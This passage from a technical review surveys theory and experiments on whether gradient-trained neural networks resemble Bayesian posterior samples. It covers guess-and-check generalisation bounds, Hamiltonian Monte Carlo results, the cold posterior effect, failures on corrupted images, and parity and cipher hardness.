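| 300 | Deeper | 70.5 | 77.0 | 78.8 |
| 300 | Wider | 68.7 | 83.6 | 84.1 |
| 600 | Base | 75.0 | 81.7 | 88.5 |
| 600 | Deeper | 72.9 | 80.0 | 85.5 |
| 600 | Wider | 77.1 | 87.3 | 89.0 |

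For the base network, SGD's lead falls from 27.4 points to 11.7 and then 6.7. Full-batch gradient descent, which computes each step from the whole training set, starts 30.2 points ahead and still leads by 13.5 at 600 images. With the wider network, SGD keeps a lead of 10.2 points and full-batch training keeps one of 11.9. Since full-batch training has no batch noise and did better than SGD in every MNIST comparison, batch noise cannot explain gradient training's advantage here.

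Pakman and colleagues also found that the curve of g against test accuracy gets sharper as the training set grows. Networks that fit 30 training images vary a good deal in how well they generalise, but nearly all those that fit 600 have about the same test accuracy, which is closer to what gradient training achieves. The researchers conclude that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data increase.

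Their results support this most clearly between 30 and 300 images. From 300 to 600 images, SGD's lead shrank in three of the six combinations of network and dataset and grew slightly in the other three, while the lead of full-batch training shrank in five of the six. SGD's accuracy also varied between runs, with a spread of 8 points for the base network at 300 images, so small changes in its lead are weak evidence.

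The trend also depends on the choice of measure. As two methods approach perfect accuracy, the difference in accuracy between them has to shrink, even if one always makes twice as many errors as the other. Measured by the ratio of their errors, the advantage of full-batch training over random sampling grew with more images on MNIST and shrank on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, random sampling on the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. The ratio also rose over this range for the other two networks. On Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the base network.

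Pakman and colleagues have shown how Peleg and Hein could be right as well as Yang and colleagues. Random sampling was still behind SGD in every comparison at 600 images, though, so they have not shown it catching up. The number of examples alone also can't explain Zhang's result on spirals, where random sampling did better with only 40. Forty points may determine a curve in the plane much better than 40 images determine the shapes of ten digits, so what matters may be the amount of data relative to the difficulty of the task. The SGD networks may also have been trained poorly, given how much initialisation mattered in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

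Networks with weights of ±1 also differ from ordinary ones because their weights cannot vary in scale, so the effect of initialisation that Peleg and Hein found in LeNet cannot arise in the same form. These networks also need a special training method. Pakman and colleagues used BinaryConnect, which updates a hidden real-valued copy of each weight and uses only its sign to compute the output. Results from comparing this method with random sampling may therefore not apply to ordinary SGD on continuous weights.

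Some evidence from ordinary networks points in the same direction. In Mingard and colleagues' experiments, Adagrad's lead over the Gaussian-process posterior also shrank with more data, in both absolute and relative terms. But all of these comparisons use average accuracy, so they test only the weakest version of the sampling claim.

### How many examples does guess-and-check need?

Random sampling should eventually generalise well if the prior gives the target function a large enough probability. Buzaglo and colleagues prove this with a short argument about how many wrong functions random sampling is likely to try.

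Guess-and-check needs at most 1/p draws on average, where p is the prior probability of the function that generated the labels. A network with a true error rate above ε has less than a (1 − ε)^N chance of classifying all N random examples correctly, which is below e^(−εN). The chance that any of the roughly 1/p networks drawn has an error rate above ε and still fits is therefore at most about e^(−εN)/p, which is small once εN is well above log(1/p).

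The exact theorem allows for the random number of draws. With probability at least 1 − δ, a guess-and-check network has an error rate below ε if

N > [−log p + 3 log(2/δ)] / ε

where log is the natural logarithm. A target that is a million times less probable needs only about 14/ε more examples, because log(10^6) is about 14.

The network in the earlier example has 10 inputs, 100 hidden neurons, one output and weights of −1, 0 or 1. If the target needs only two hidden neurons, fixing 120 weights is enough to reproduce it, so p is at least 3^−120 and −log p is at most 132. For an error rate below 10 percent with 99 percent confidence, the theorem requires about 1,480 examples. A target that needs 50 neurons requires about 6,750. A standard bound that treats all 3^1,100 weight settings alike would require about 12,100 for either target.

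The number of examples is modest, but by the same estimate of p, guess-and-check could take as many as 3^120 draws (about 10^57) to succeed. Generalisation depends on the logarithm of p, while running time depends on p itself, so guess-and-check can generalise well even on problems where it would take far too long to run.

These are upper limits, and they can be far too high. With 1,000 hidden neurons instead of 100, the limit for the two-neuron target would be about 11,400 examples, because another 900 output weights have to be fixed at zero. Peleg and Hein did not see generalisation decline when they widened their networks. Buzaglo and colleagues show that extra width in deep networks raises the limit much less if each neuron has its own scaling parameter, since setting that one parameter to zero switches off the neuron's incoming weights.

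The theorem also requires a small network that computes the target. Buzaglo and colleagues estimated how small it would have to be for the bound to match the error rates of image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in many categories. For ResNet50, which has an error rate of 25 percent, every layer would have to shrink to about 5 percent of its original width, leaving about 159,000 weights. Nobody knows whether such a network exists, and ordinary training might fail to find it if it did. The theorem does not cover the networks of Pakman and colleagues, because its counting argument needs zero to be among the allowed weights.

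The argument needs a further step when weights are continuous, because an exact copy of a small network inside a large one fixes some weights at precise values, and the set of such copies has zero volume. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) supplies this step by showing that the copied weights can all vary a little without changing the output much. If a ReLU network of width w and depth d computes the target, a randomly drawn network of width W and depth D that fits n examples has an error rate of order wdWD/n, ignoring logarithms and constants. A rate based on the total number of weights in the large network would instead grow with W².

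Madhow and Wang also allow some labels to be wrong. If a fraction r of the labels are wrong and the network is deep enough, their bound on the error rate is of order rW, where W is the network's width. For a network 100 neurons wide, the bound is uninformative once more than about 1 percent of the labels are wrong. The true error can probably be much lower, since Mingard and colleagues' estimated posterior still classified most new digits correctly with 20 percent of the training labels randomised.

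Not every model has a favourable prior. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) prove that guess-and-check, which draws weights at random until they fit the training data, fails to generalise in wide matrix factorisation.

Where the bound of Buzaglo and colleagues does apply, it also limits how much of the fitting volume can belong to networks that generalise badly. In the two-neuron example with 10,000 training examples, networks with an error rate of 10 percent or more would almost certainly make up less than one part in 10^62 of the weight settings that fit. An optimiser that generalised this badly would have to end up in that tiny region, and the region's small volume does not rule this out. Peleg and Hein's SGD networks regularly ended up in an uncommon part of the fitting volume, though one where networks generalise better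 than usual.

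## Do networks sampled from the true posterior behave like trained ones?

Guess-and-check becomes impractical after a few dozen images, and a Gaussian process replaces the finite network with an infinitely wide one. Researchers can instead sample the posterior of an ordinary network on a full-sized dataset, though this takes an enormous amount of computation. When test images resemble the training images, averaging the predictions of these samples gives results close to those of a group of trained networks. On corrupted images, the samples' averaged predictions can be far worse than the trained networks' predictions. Much of this difference comes from weights that the training data don't determine.

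### Sampling with a simulated particle

Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws samples with a random walk that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its probability. *Bayesian Neural Networks* (2021) explains that the most relevant MCMC methods need only a function proportional to the posterior. The prior times the likelihood is such a function, so these methods don't require computing P(S).

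Small random steps explore millions of weights very slowly. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) makes long moves by treating the weights w as the position of a particle that slides over a landscape whose height is minus the log of the posterior. Each iteration has three parts:

1. Draw a random momentum m, with one standard Gaussian component for each weight.
2. Simulate the particle's motion for a fixed time in many small steps. The slope of the landscape changes the momentum, and the momentum changes the weights.
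3. Compare the energy, which is the height plus half the squared length of m, before and after. Accept the new weights with probability min(1, e^(old energy − new energy)), and otherwise keep the old ones.

The third part corrects for errors in the simulation, which change the energy that exact motion would conserve. SGLD's samples are biased because it lacks this correction and estimates its gradients from batches.

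A single weight with a Gaussian distribution of mean 0 and standard deviation α shows why long moves help. The weight oscillates, with w(t) = w₀ cos(t/α) + αm₀ sin(t/α). After a quarter of a cycle, at t = πα/2, the first term is zero and the weight equals αm₀, which is an exact draw from the Gaussian and doesn't depend on the starting point.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used this travel time for whole networks in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* They ran HMC on a 20-layer residual network with 40,960 CIFAR-10 images, using 512 of Google's TPU chips. With their prior variance of 1/5 and steps of 10^-5, each sample took 70,248 steps, and every step needed the gradient over the whole training set. They ran three chains, discarded the first 50 samples of each and kept the next 240, which took over 60 million passes through the data in total. One SGD run took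 500 passes, so each posterior sample took as many passes as training about 140 networks.

No test can prove that a chain has explored the whole posterior, because every chain might miss the same region. The researchers used a standard check, R-hat, which compares the variation in the pooled samples from all chains with the average variation within each chain. If the chains are stuck in different places, R-hat is well above 1. It was below 1.1 for about 91 percent of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98 percent on a film-review task. For some weights it was very large, so the chains were sampling different parts of weight space.

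The claim about SGD concerns functions, so mixing of the predictions matters more than mixing of the weights. But even the predictions had not mixed fully. *Do Bayesian Neural Networks Need To Be Fully Stochastic?* (2022) reanalyses the same CIFAR-10 samples and finds that the chains' accuracies differ by up to 8 percent on some kinds of corrupted image, much more than accuracy varies within a chain.

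### Agreement on ordinary test images

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues averaged the predictions of their HMC samples and compared the result with several methods that need less compute. One was a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of networks trained separately from different random starts. Their ensemble had 50 networks trained with SGD.

The ensemble is the best test of the sampling claim because it estimates the average prediction under P_SGD, while HMC estimates the average under the posterior. If the two distributions were equal, these averages would be equal too. In the table, "agreement" is the percentage of images on which a method's top answer matches HMC's. The HMC row compares one chain with the other two combined, which shows how much agreement to expect between two runs of the same method. The corrupted images are CIFAR-10 test images with 16 kinds of distortion, such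 as noise and blur, at five intensities.

| Method | Accuracy, clean | Agreement, clean | Accuracy, corrupted | Agreement, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 94.0 | 70.9 | 86.0 |
| One SGD network | 83.4 | 85.5 | 71.0 | 72.0 |
| Deep ensemble | 88.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 | 79.3 |
| SGLD | 89.3 | 91.5 | 78.8 | 78.0 |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 88.8 | 75.4 | 75.5 |

On clean images, the ensemble's predictions matched HMC's only 2.5 percentage points less often than the HMC chains' predictions matched each other. The ensemble was also closer to HMC than mean-field variational inference was, a standard Bayesian approximation that fits a separate Gaussian to each weight. The single SGD network's lower accuracy is not evidence against the sampling claim, since a single posterior sample would also be less accurate than the average of hundreds.

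On corrupted images, the shortfall in agreement grew to 6.7 points, and the ensemble was 6 points more accurate than HMC.

The posterior in this experiment differed slightly from P_B. Its likelihood was graded instead of all-or-nothing, and the researchers chose the prior variance using held-out accuracy instead of taking it from the distribution of SGD's starting weights.

### The cold posterior effect

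By contrast, Wenzel, Roth and colleagues had earlier reported in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) that posterior averages predicted systematically worse than single networks trained with SGD. Sharpening the posterior by raising it to the power 1/T, with a temperature T below 1, improved predictions. At T = 0.1, this is like counting every training example, and the prior, ten times. Researchers call the improvement the cold posterior effect.

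If the effect were general, it would be a problem for the idea that SGD samples from this posterior. An average over networks normally predicts better than the individual networks do, so a single network that beats the average is unlikely to be a typical draw. The effect is less directly relevant to P_B, which is the same at every temperature.

Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues blamed the effect largely on data augmentation, which means training on randomly altered copies of each image. Using the code from the earlier experiment, they found that lowering T from 1 to 0.1 raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.5 to 91.1 percent with augmentation, but reduced it from 86.9 to 85.2 percent without. Altered copies provide extra information that isn't included in the usual likelihood, and a lower temperature may partly correct for this. In their own HMC runs on film reviews, without augmentation, T =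 1 gave the best accuracy of the temperatures they tried.

Another explanation is that people curate datasets by leaving out ambiguous images. Suppose an image is included only if three people independently choose the same label. If each would choose that label with probability p, all three do so with probability p³. A model that uses p as the likelihood therefore gives the label too little weight, and T = 1/3 would correct the likelihood. *Cold Posteriors through PAC-Bayes* (2022) notes that curation accounts for only part of the effect.

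Wenzel and colleagues suspected that the Gaussian prior caused the effect. Changing the prior helps in some cases, but the effect persists in others. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found little sensitivity to the prior on film reviews, where three differently shaped priors gave accuracies between 86.3 and 86.9 percent.

These explanations are compatible. *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) reproduces the effect with each of the three factors alone, which is evidence against augmentation being the only cause. *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2024) argues that the effect always implies underfitting, meaning that the ordinary posterior does not fit the data closely enough. Each of the three factors could cause underfitting by making the posterior give the data too little weight relative to the prior, but as of 2024 researchers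 had not agreed on a single cause.

### Failures on corrupted images

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) then studied why HMC did so badly on corrupted images. In *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, they compared HMC averages with networks trained by SGD with weight decay. Covariate shift means the inputs change between training and testing, but the correct label for any given input stays the same.

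The clearest case was the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network. The HMC average classified 44 percent of heavily pixelated images correctly, while a single trained network classified 69 percent correctly, although HMC was more than 5 percentage points better on clean images. The gap on pixelated images is much larger than the differences between HMC chains, so incomplete mixing probably doesn't explain it.

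They found a similar pattern in a fully connected network trained on clean MNIST digits:

| Test images | Trained network | HMC average |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 43.2% |
| Changed brightness | 50.6% | 22.3% |
| Changed scale | 77.6% | 69.5% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.1% |
| Added stripes | 34.1% | 34.8% |

Averaging more samples would not close these gaps. On noisy images of another type, accuracy rose from 85.3 percent with 10 samples to 90.7 percent with 100, but only to 91.3 percent with 1,200. On images with changed brightness, accuracy stayed between 20 and 24 percent.

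The posterior is sometimes more robust than a single trained network. In one test, researchers altered the training images so that ten pixels revealed the label, then removed this clue from the test images. With a convolutional network, averages over HMC samples scored 64.3 percent, compared with 48.6 percent for a single trained network and 73.0 percent for a deep ensemble. With a fully connected network, HMC did slightly better than both the single network and the ensemble.

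### Weights that the training data leave free

In MNIST, many pixels near the edge are black in every image, which the network receives as an input of zero. The weights attached to these pixels are multiplied by zero, so they don't affect the training predictions or the likelihood. If the prior treats these weights as independent of the others, their posterior is the same as their prior. Every posterior sample therefore has random weights attached to these pixels.

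Weight decay has the opposite effect. Since the data exert no pull on the edge weights, nothing stops it from shrinking them towards zero.

Suppose a neuron receives an input of 1 from a digit, and noise with a standard deviation of 3 is added to 100 edge pixels that were always black in training. The prior in the MNIST experiment gave each weight a standard deviation of 0.1, so across posterior samples the noise adds a random amount to the neuron's input, with a standard deviation of about √100 × 3 × 0.1 = 3. In the network with weight decay, the noise adds almost nothing.

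With a ReLU activation, the neuron outputs zero in about 37 percent of posterior samples, and in many of the others its output is far too large. The average output is about 1.76, whereas the trained network outputs 1. In a linear model, the random contributions would cancel on average, so the mean prediction would be right even though individual samples were badly wrong. The mean prediction of a nonlinear network can be wrong too.

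Inputs that vary can cause the same problem. If two pixels always have equal values, the data constrain only the sum of their weights, and the difference between the weights keeps its prior distribution. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove that this happens for any direction in which the training inputs never vary. In MNIST networks, they found that along directions in which the training images hardly varied, the posterior weights almost exactly followed the prior, while the trained weights were close to zero. Adding noise to test images along those directions hurt the HMC average but barely affected the trained network. Noise along the directions with the most variation hurt both about equally.

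Convolutional networks have the same weakness at the level of small image patches, because each filter processes only one patch at a time. Moving a digit sideways does little harm because the image still contains the same kinds of patches, whereas noise creates patches unlike any in training.

The same problem can occur in hidden layers. If a neuron outputs zero on every training input, the weights leading out of it also keep their prior values, and the neuron's output will pass through them when an unfamiliar input activates it.

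To test the explanation, the researchers gave the first-layer weights a smaller prior variance in directions where the training inputs varied little. On noisy MNIST images, this raised the accuracy of a convolutional network's HMC average from 32.7 to 58.3 percent. It helped little when the brightness changed, because adding a constant to every pixel also shifts a filter's output by that constant times the sum of the filter's weights. A prior that kept these sums small did help with brightness changes.

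Small training sets leave more directions in weight space unconstrained. With 50 MNIST images, the trained network scored 66.4 percent on ordinary test images and the HMC average scored 53.4 percent. With 1,000 images, they scored 90.2 and 90.3 percent, respectively. Pakman and colleagues found a similar narrowing gap between gradient training and random sampling. Weight decay cannot explain their result, because the weights in their networks are either −1 or 1 and cannot shrink.

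### Is this a failure of the sampling claim?

Most of the accuracies above compare an average over posterior samples with one trained network. If SGD samples from the posterior, single posterior samples should resemble single trained networks, but on noisy images they differ from trained networks even more than the averages do. In a similar MNIST experiment with noise of standard deviation 3, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues found that SGD networks scored nearly 60 percent and individual HMC samples only about 20 percent. On clean test images, all the methods had similar accuracy. At a temperature of 0.001, HMC was about as robust as SGD.

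This is strong evidence that these trained networks were not samples from these posteriors. It is weaker evidence against P_SGD ≈ P_B, because of the choice of prior and the use of weight decay. Without weight decay, SGD never changes a weight attached to a pixel that is black in every training image. If the prior is the distribution of starting weights, as in Mingard and colleagues' experiments, that weight has the same distribution under SGD and under the posterior. The two-weight linear model also matched its posterior because gradient descent never changed the direction that the data did not constrain.

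Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues found that SGD remained robust without weight decay, which they attribute to its small starting weights. When they widened the range of starting weights, SGD became less robust to most corruptions. For a network with 784 input pixels, Kaiming initialisation gives the first-layer weights a standard deviation of about 0.05, half that of the prior in the example. The edge pixels would then cause half as much disturbance, both in SGD and in a posterior that used this starting distribution as its prior.

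There is therefore no reason to expect the free weights to cause a mismatch when the prior equals the initialisation and there is no weight decay. But many practitioners use weight decay, which can make trained networks behave differently from posterior samples on unfamiliar inputs while leaving ordinary test accuracy almost unchanged. Anyone who uses the posterior to predict what a network has learned, including its goals, needs to account for this effect.

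### Sampling around a trained network

HMC takes too much computation for most networks, so newer methods usually start from networks that an optimiser has already trained. In *Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry*, Schlager, Sommer and colleagues (2026) trained several networks with the popular optimiser AdamW and started a separate sampler from each. They reused AdamW's running averages of the gradients and squared gradients to set the scale of the sampler's moves in each layer. They call this two-stage approach "post-Bayesian".

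On CIFAR-10, sampling raised accuracy from 90.2 percent for a deep ensemble to as much as 91.5 percent. It also slightly improved the predictions of a transformer (the kind of network behind most language models) trained on Shakespeare. A sampler that readjusted its scales during the run gained less. The researchers think this was because the adjustment erased differences between the chains.

Good predictions don't show that a sampler is drawing from the right distribution. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) explains that existing guarantees for SGLD probably don't apply to neural networks, because they assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows far from a minimum. If the loss is w⁴, for example, gradient steps with a learning rate of 0.01 take a weight from 10 to −30 and then to 1,050. SGLD lacks the accept-or-reject step that would normally stop such a run in HMC.

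They therefore test whether a sampler correctly describes the region around one minimum. Their benchmark uses deep linear networks, which multiply several weight matrices without any activation function, because mathematicians can calculate the local learning coefficient λ of these networks exactly. A sampler started at the minimum w₀ gives the estimate

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss of the samples − loss at w₀)

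where n is the number of training examples and β is the inverse temperature. An added penalty keeps the sampler near w₀. The most accurate method was a version of SGLD that rescales each weight's steps using recent gradients, and it worked on networks with up to about 100 million weights.

A sampler can pass this test and still give the wrong probabilities for functions. Suppose one region contains 99 percent of the posterior and another contains 1 percent, but training ends in each equally often. If samplers start from trained networks and stay nearby, about half of their samples will come from each region, however well each sampler explores the region it starts in. The samples therefore reflect how often training reaches each region, and they cannot show whether those frequencies match the posterior.

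Knowing λ for both regions would not solve the problem, because the volume of weights within ε of the minimum loss is roughly cε^λ, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and so also depends on c. The benchmark checks only λ. Two regions can have the same λ while c is a thousand times larger in one, which would make that region about a thousand times as probable under a flat prior.

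## Which functions does one method find and the other almost never?

Gradient descent and Bayesian inference can each regularly learn some functions that the other misses, even if their average accuracy is similar. Gradient descent can recover low-rank matrices and parities of a few bits from much less data than an infinitely wide Bayesian network with fixed features needs. Posterior sampling would learn large parities and ciphers that gradient descent almost never finds, but no known algorithm could draw those samples in a reasonable time.

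### A small prior does not imply a small posterior

Posterior sampling can find a function that random weights almost never produce, because the function's posterior probability depends on its share of the prior mass among functions that fit the data.

Suppose a target function has a prior probability of 2^-1000, and all the other functions that fit the training set have a combined prior probability of 2^-1010. The target's posterior probability is then 1/(1 + 2^-10), or about 99.9 percent. Guess-and-check would need about 10^301 draws to find a network that fits, which is too many to run, but nearly every network it found would compute the target function.

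A modest amount of data can make the rivals this rare. If every rival is wrong on half of all inputs, each random training example halves their total mass on average, and 1,010 examples reduce it to 2^-1010. If every rival is wrong on only a tenth of inputs, the same reduction takes about 6,600 examples.

Posterior sampling can also miss a function with a fairly large prior probability. If a function has a prior probability of one in a million, and the other functions that fit the data have a total prior probability of one in ten, its posterior probability is only about one in 100,000. So to show that posterior sampling almost never finds a function, we have to show that the other functions that fit the data have far more total prior probability.

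### Reconstructing a low-rank matrix

Alexander and colleagues prove that this happens in matrix factorisation, a simple model that theorists use to study neural networks. The learner has to reconstruct an unknown matrix from measurements that are each a weighted sum of its entries. There are fewer measurements than entries, but the matrix has low rank, which means that its rows are combinations of a few basic rows.

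For example, suppose the top row of a 2 × 2 matrix is (6, 2) and the bottom row is (3, ?). If the matrix has rank one, the bottom row must be half the top row, so the missing entry is 1.

The learner represents the matrix as a product W₂W₁, where the width k is the number of columns in W₂ and rows in W₁. If k = 1, every product has rank one, and any random draw that fits the three known entries has the right fourth entry. With a larger k, each entry is a sum of k random terms, so the entries become jointly Gaussian as k grows, by the central limit theorem. They are also uncorrelated, because the weights are independent and symmetric around zero. Jointly Gaussian variables that are uncorrelated are independent, so in a very wide product the three known entries give no information about the fourth.

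The theorem extends this to any number of measurements. As the width grows, the probability that a guess-and-check solution has a low error on the unmeasured part approaches the probability for a random draw that ignores the data. For Gaussian weights, the difference shrinks at least as fast as 1/√k. The theorem also covers deeper products with an activation function between the matrices if the function is antisymmetric, which includes tanh but not ReLU.

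Gradient descent behaves differently if it starts from tiny weights. In a product of two matrices, each layer's gradient is multiplied by the other layer's weights, so patterns grow roughly exponentially at first. If two patterns start equally strong and grow at rates 2 and 1, the first is about 148 times as strong as the second after five units of time. Gradient descent can therefore fit the data with a few strong patterns while the others are still close to zero. Alexander and colleagues cite an earlier proof that gradient descent recovers the low-rank matrix with high probability. The proof requires two layers, no activation function, extremely small starting weights, and measurements that roughly preserve the size of low-rank matrices.

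The experiments agree with the theory. They used 15 measurements of 5 × 5 matrices of rank one and 100 million random draws for guess-and-check. As the width increased, guess-and-check became no better than a random draw. Gradient descent did well at every width, though less well with leaky ReLU, an activation that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

The theorem fixes how closely guess-and-check must fit the measurements and then lets the width grow. It doesn't establish whether a stricter tolerance at each width would help. Alexander and colleagues show that it would not, but only in a special case with two linear layers and a target matrix of zeros.

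A more serious limitation for the sampling claim is that the two methods use different weight scales. Guess-and-check draws weights at the usual scale, while gradient descent in the width experiments started from weights a thousand times smaller. The claim that P_SGD ≈ P_B, however, compares gradient descent with a posterior whose prior is the distribution from which gradient descent starts.

The scale of the prior could matter a great deal. Half the sum of the squared weights needed to build a matrix is at least its nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values. In the 2 × 2 example, the nuclear norm is 7.07 if the missing entry is 1 and 7.81 if it is 0. Under a Gaussian prior with a variance of 0.01 for each weight, the most probable weights that give 1 have about e^74 times the density of the most probable weights that give 0. If the width is fixed and the prior variance is small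 enough, this preference outweighs any difference in the volume of weights that give each value. A posterior whose prior matches gradient descent's tiny starting weights might then favour the low-rank matrix too. The theorem proves that gradient descent can beat the posterior under a standard prior, but not that it departs from the posterior under this matching prior.

Depth has the opposite effect to width. A product of many random square matrices stretches one direction far more than the others. If each factor stretches the leading direction 1.5 times as much as the next, ten factors stretch it 58 times as much, so the product is close to rank one. Alexander and colleagues prove that guess-and-check fails to recover a rank-one target with probability of order 1/d, where d is the depth. This theorem requires linear layers and a prior that rescales every product to the same size.

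The bias of deep products toward rank one helps only if it suits the target. With rank-two targets, gradient descent did worse at large depths, apparently because it found lower-rank matrices that fit the limited data.

### Parities and functions of one direction

Trained networks and fixed-kernel methods, such as the NNGP and NTK, differ in their ability to learn parities. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) compares a parity to a light bulb controlled by k of n switches, where flipping any one of the k switches changes the bulb's state. If we write each switch as +1 or −1, the label is the product of the k relevant switches. Knowing only some of these k switches gives no information about the label, so the examples look like random noise until the learner has found all of them.

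If four of 100 switches matter, there are 3,921,225 possible parities. Any two of them disagree on half of all inputs, so each example rules out about half of the remaining wrong ones. A learner that checked every parity could almost certainly find the right one from 40 examples.

A kernel method needs far more examples. Its average prediction after m examples is a weighted sum of m functions, one for each training input, and the labels affect only the weights. Because parities are uncorrelated, m functions can capture at most m/3,921,225 of a parity's variance, on average over all the parities of four switches. With 10,000 examples, this is about a quarter of one percent. If k grows with n, the number of examples it needs grows faster than any polynomial in n. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2022) uses parities in a similar way to prove a lower bound for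 methods with fixed features.

Similar reasoning applies to functions of the form g(u · x), which vary along only one unknown direction u. A kernel that treats all directions alike must spread its prior over all of them. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, there are 171,600 independent cubic patterns, so 10,000 examples let such a kernel capture at most about 6 percent of the purely cubic part of g(u · x), averaged over directions. A network that can adapt its hidden layer needs to find only the 100 numbers in u and the shape of g.

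### Is the gap with Bayesian networks or with infinite width?

These results are stronger evidence against fixed features than against Bayesian inference. Göring and colleagues also used Bayesian inference when they sampled finite networks on sparse parity, but unlike the NNGP, those networks adapt their features to the data.

Infinitely wide networks can learn features under the kind of scaling that Bauer and colleagues used, so infinite width is not the obstacle either. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) studies such a "mean-field" scaling, in which the output is the average of N neurons' contributions instead of their sum divided by √N.

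For a given target, let π_N(ε) be the prior probability that a network of width N has a mean squared error of at most ε. For large N, this probability falls roughly like e^(−Ns), where s is a cost per neuron that Vaintrob and Hänni call the reduced entropy. They prove that, for networks of fixed depth with binary inputs, three conditions are equivalent as the number of inputs grows:

- The infinitely wide posterior learns the target from a polynomial number of examples.
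- A network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target to a small error.
- The reduced entropy s grows only polynomially.

One part of the proof copies a small network into a wide one. Each small neuron becomes a large group of neurons with nearly the same weights, and small differences within a group average out. The penalty per neuron depends on the size of the small network and not on N, so a target that a small network can compute has a small s. Another part works in reverse and selects a polynomial number of neurons from the wide network. It keeps the few directions in which the data have changed the neurons and redraws the rest from the prior. This small network makes almost the same prediction as the wide one on every input.

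A small network can compute a parity, so a mean-field posterior can learn it from a polynomial number of examples, while the NNGP cannot when k grows with n. The failure of guess-and-check in wide matrix factorisation is probably similar, because it depends on a limit where the entries become independent Gaussians.

Vaintrob and Hänni's theorem requires a bounded activation function, which excludes ReLU. It also uses a graded likelihood instead of the all-or-nothing one in P_B. Vaintrob and Hänni state that they do not claim training finds the posterior.

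Finite width doesn't guarantee an advantage over a kernel. *Bayes-optimal Learning of Deep Random Networks of Extensive-width* (2023) describes a setting where the number of training examples is proportional to the number of inputs, and wide but finite ReLU networks give the same Bayesian estimate as the Gaussian-process kernel. This fits with Göring and colleagues' finding that features appear only once there is enough data.

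### Functions that gradient descent misses

Buzaglo and colleagues' bound implies that posterior sampling learns any function with enough prior mass from a modest number of examples. Gradient descent can't always do this, and the standard example is parity functions over many bits.

A ReLU network with 50 hidden neurons can compute the parity of 50 unknown switches out of 100. It adds up the 50 inputs and turns the sum into a zigzag that alternates between 1 and −1. If the learner is a network with 1,000 hidden neurons, and each of its weights is a random integer from −128 to 127, fixing 6,051 weights and biases is enough to reproduce the parity. The parity's prior probability is therefore at least 256^-6051. By the bound, after about 336,000 examples, a posterior sample would have an error rate below 10 percent with 99 percent confidence.

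Gradient descent would almost certainly fail with this much data. There are about 10^29 parities of 50 switches, and with squared loss, the labels affect the expected gradient for a weight θ only through the average of

y × ∂f/∂θ

where y is the label and f is the network's output. This average is the correlation between the parity and the output's sensitivity to that weight. Because different parities are uncorrelated, the squared correlations for all 10^29 of them add up to no more than the mean square of ∂f/∂θ. The average squared correlation is therefore at most about 10^-29 of that mean square. A batch of B examples has sampling noise with a mean square of roughly 1/B of the same quantity, so the signal is invisible unless B is close to 10^29.

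In practice, the gradient is almost the same whichever 50 switches matter. A large enough network may memorise the training set and reach zero error on it, but it will still do no better than chance on new inputs.

This is a statistical-query lower bound, which applies to any learner that uses only noisy averages over the data. *A Theoretical Analysis on Feature Learning in Neural Networks* uses a 1994 result of this kind to show that learning can be hard when the inputs have no helpful structure. It also explains that the bound does not apply when the input distribution is related to the labelling function, and that networks can then learn in polynomial time. For example, if the relevant switches usually moved together, a network could find them from the inputs alone. Natural images have plenty of structure, so we may not learn much about them from results for parities on uniformly random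 bits.

The difficulty also depends on k, the number of bits in the parity. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) shows that sign SGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient component, matches the lower bound for parities of k bits. Gradient methods can therefore learn parities of few bits, but the computation required rises steeply with k.

### Why a fast algorithm cannot always sample the posterior

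Noiseless parities are hard for gradient descent but easy for some other algorithms. Each example gives a linear equation about which input bits matter, so an algorithm that solves linear equations can find those bits quickly. Functions from cryptography are harder because no known fast algorithm can learn them.

Suppose the input is a block of 128 bits and the label is the first bit of its encryption under a secret 128-bit key. The label is quick to compute with the key, so a network of moderate size can compute it if the key is built into its weights. If fixing ten million 8-bit weights is enough to implement this function, its prior probability is at least 256^-10,000,000. The bound of Buzaglo and colleagues then requires about 550 million examples for an error rate below 10 percent, which is far fewer than the 3 × 10^38 possible keys.

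A sample from the posterior would therefore predict most of the labels correctly. A fast algorithm that could draw such a sample would break the cipher, because a secure cipher's output should look random to anyone who has neither the key nor enough time to search for it. Cryptographers formalize this with families of functions whose keys can be made longer, and they assume that no polynomial-time algorithm can tell such a function from a random one. Under this assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can sample the posterior for every training set.

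The same limit applies to approximate samplers. An algorithm whose distribution over functions differed from the posterior by at most 10 percent in total probability would still break the cipher about nine times in ten. Langevin dynamics and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo would take impractically long to converge on this problem.

The argument rules out P_SGD ≈ P_B as a universal law. It leaves open whether SGD approximates the posterior well on the data people use in practice, where partly correct features usually reduce the loss and so provide a useful gradient. The two distributions probably differ most on functions that don't reduce the loss until many parts are right at once. The posterior can give such a function high probability even if SGD has almost no chance of finding it.

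### Estimating the volume around a trained network

Nobody can compute the prior mass of every function that fits the data for real networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) instead estimates the probability that random weights would land in a region around one trained network.

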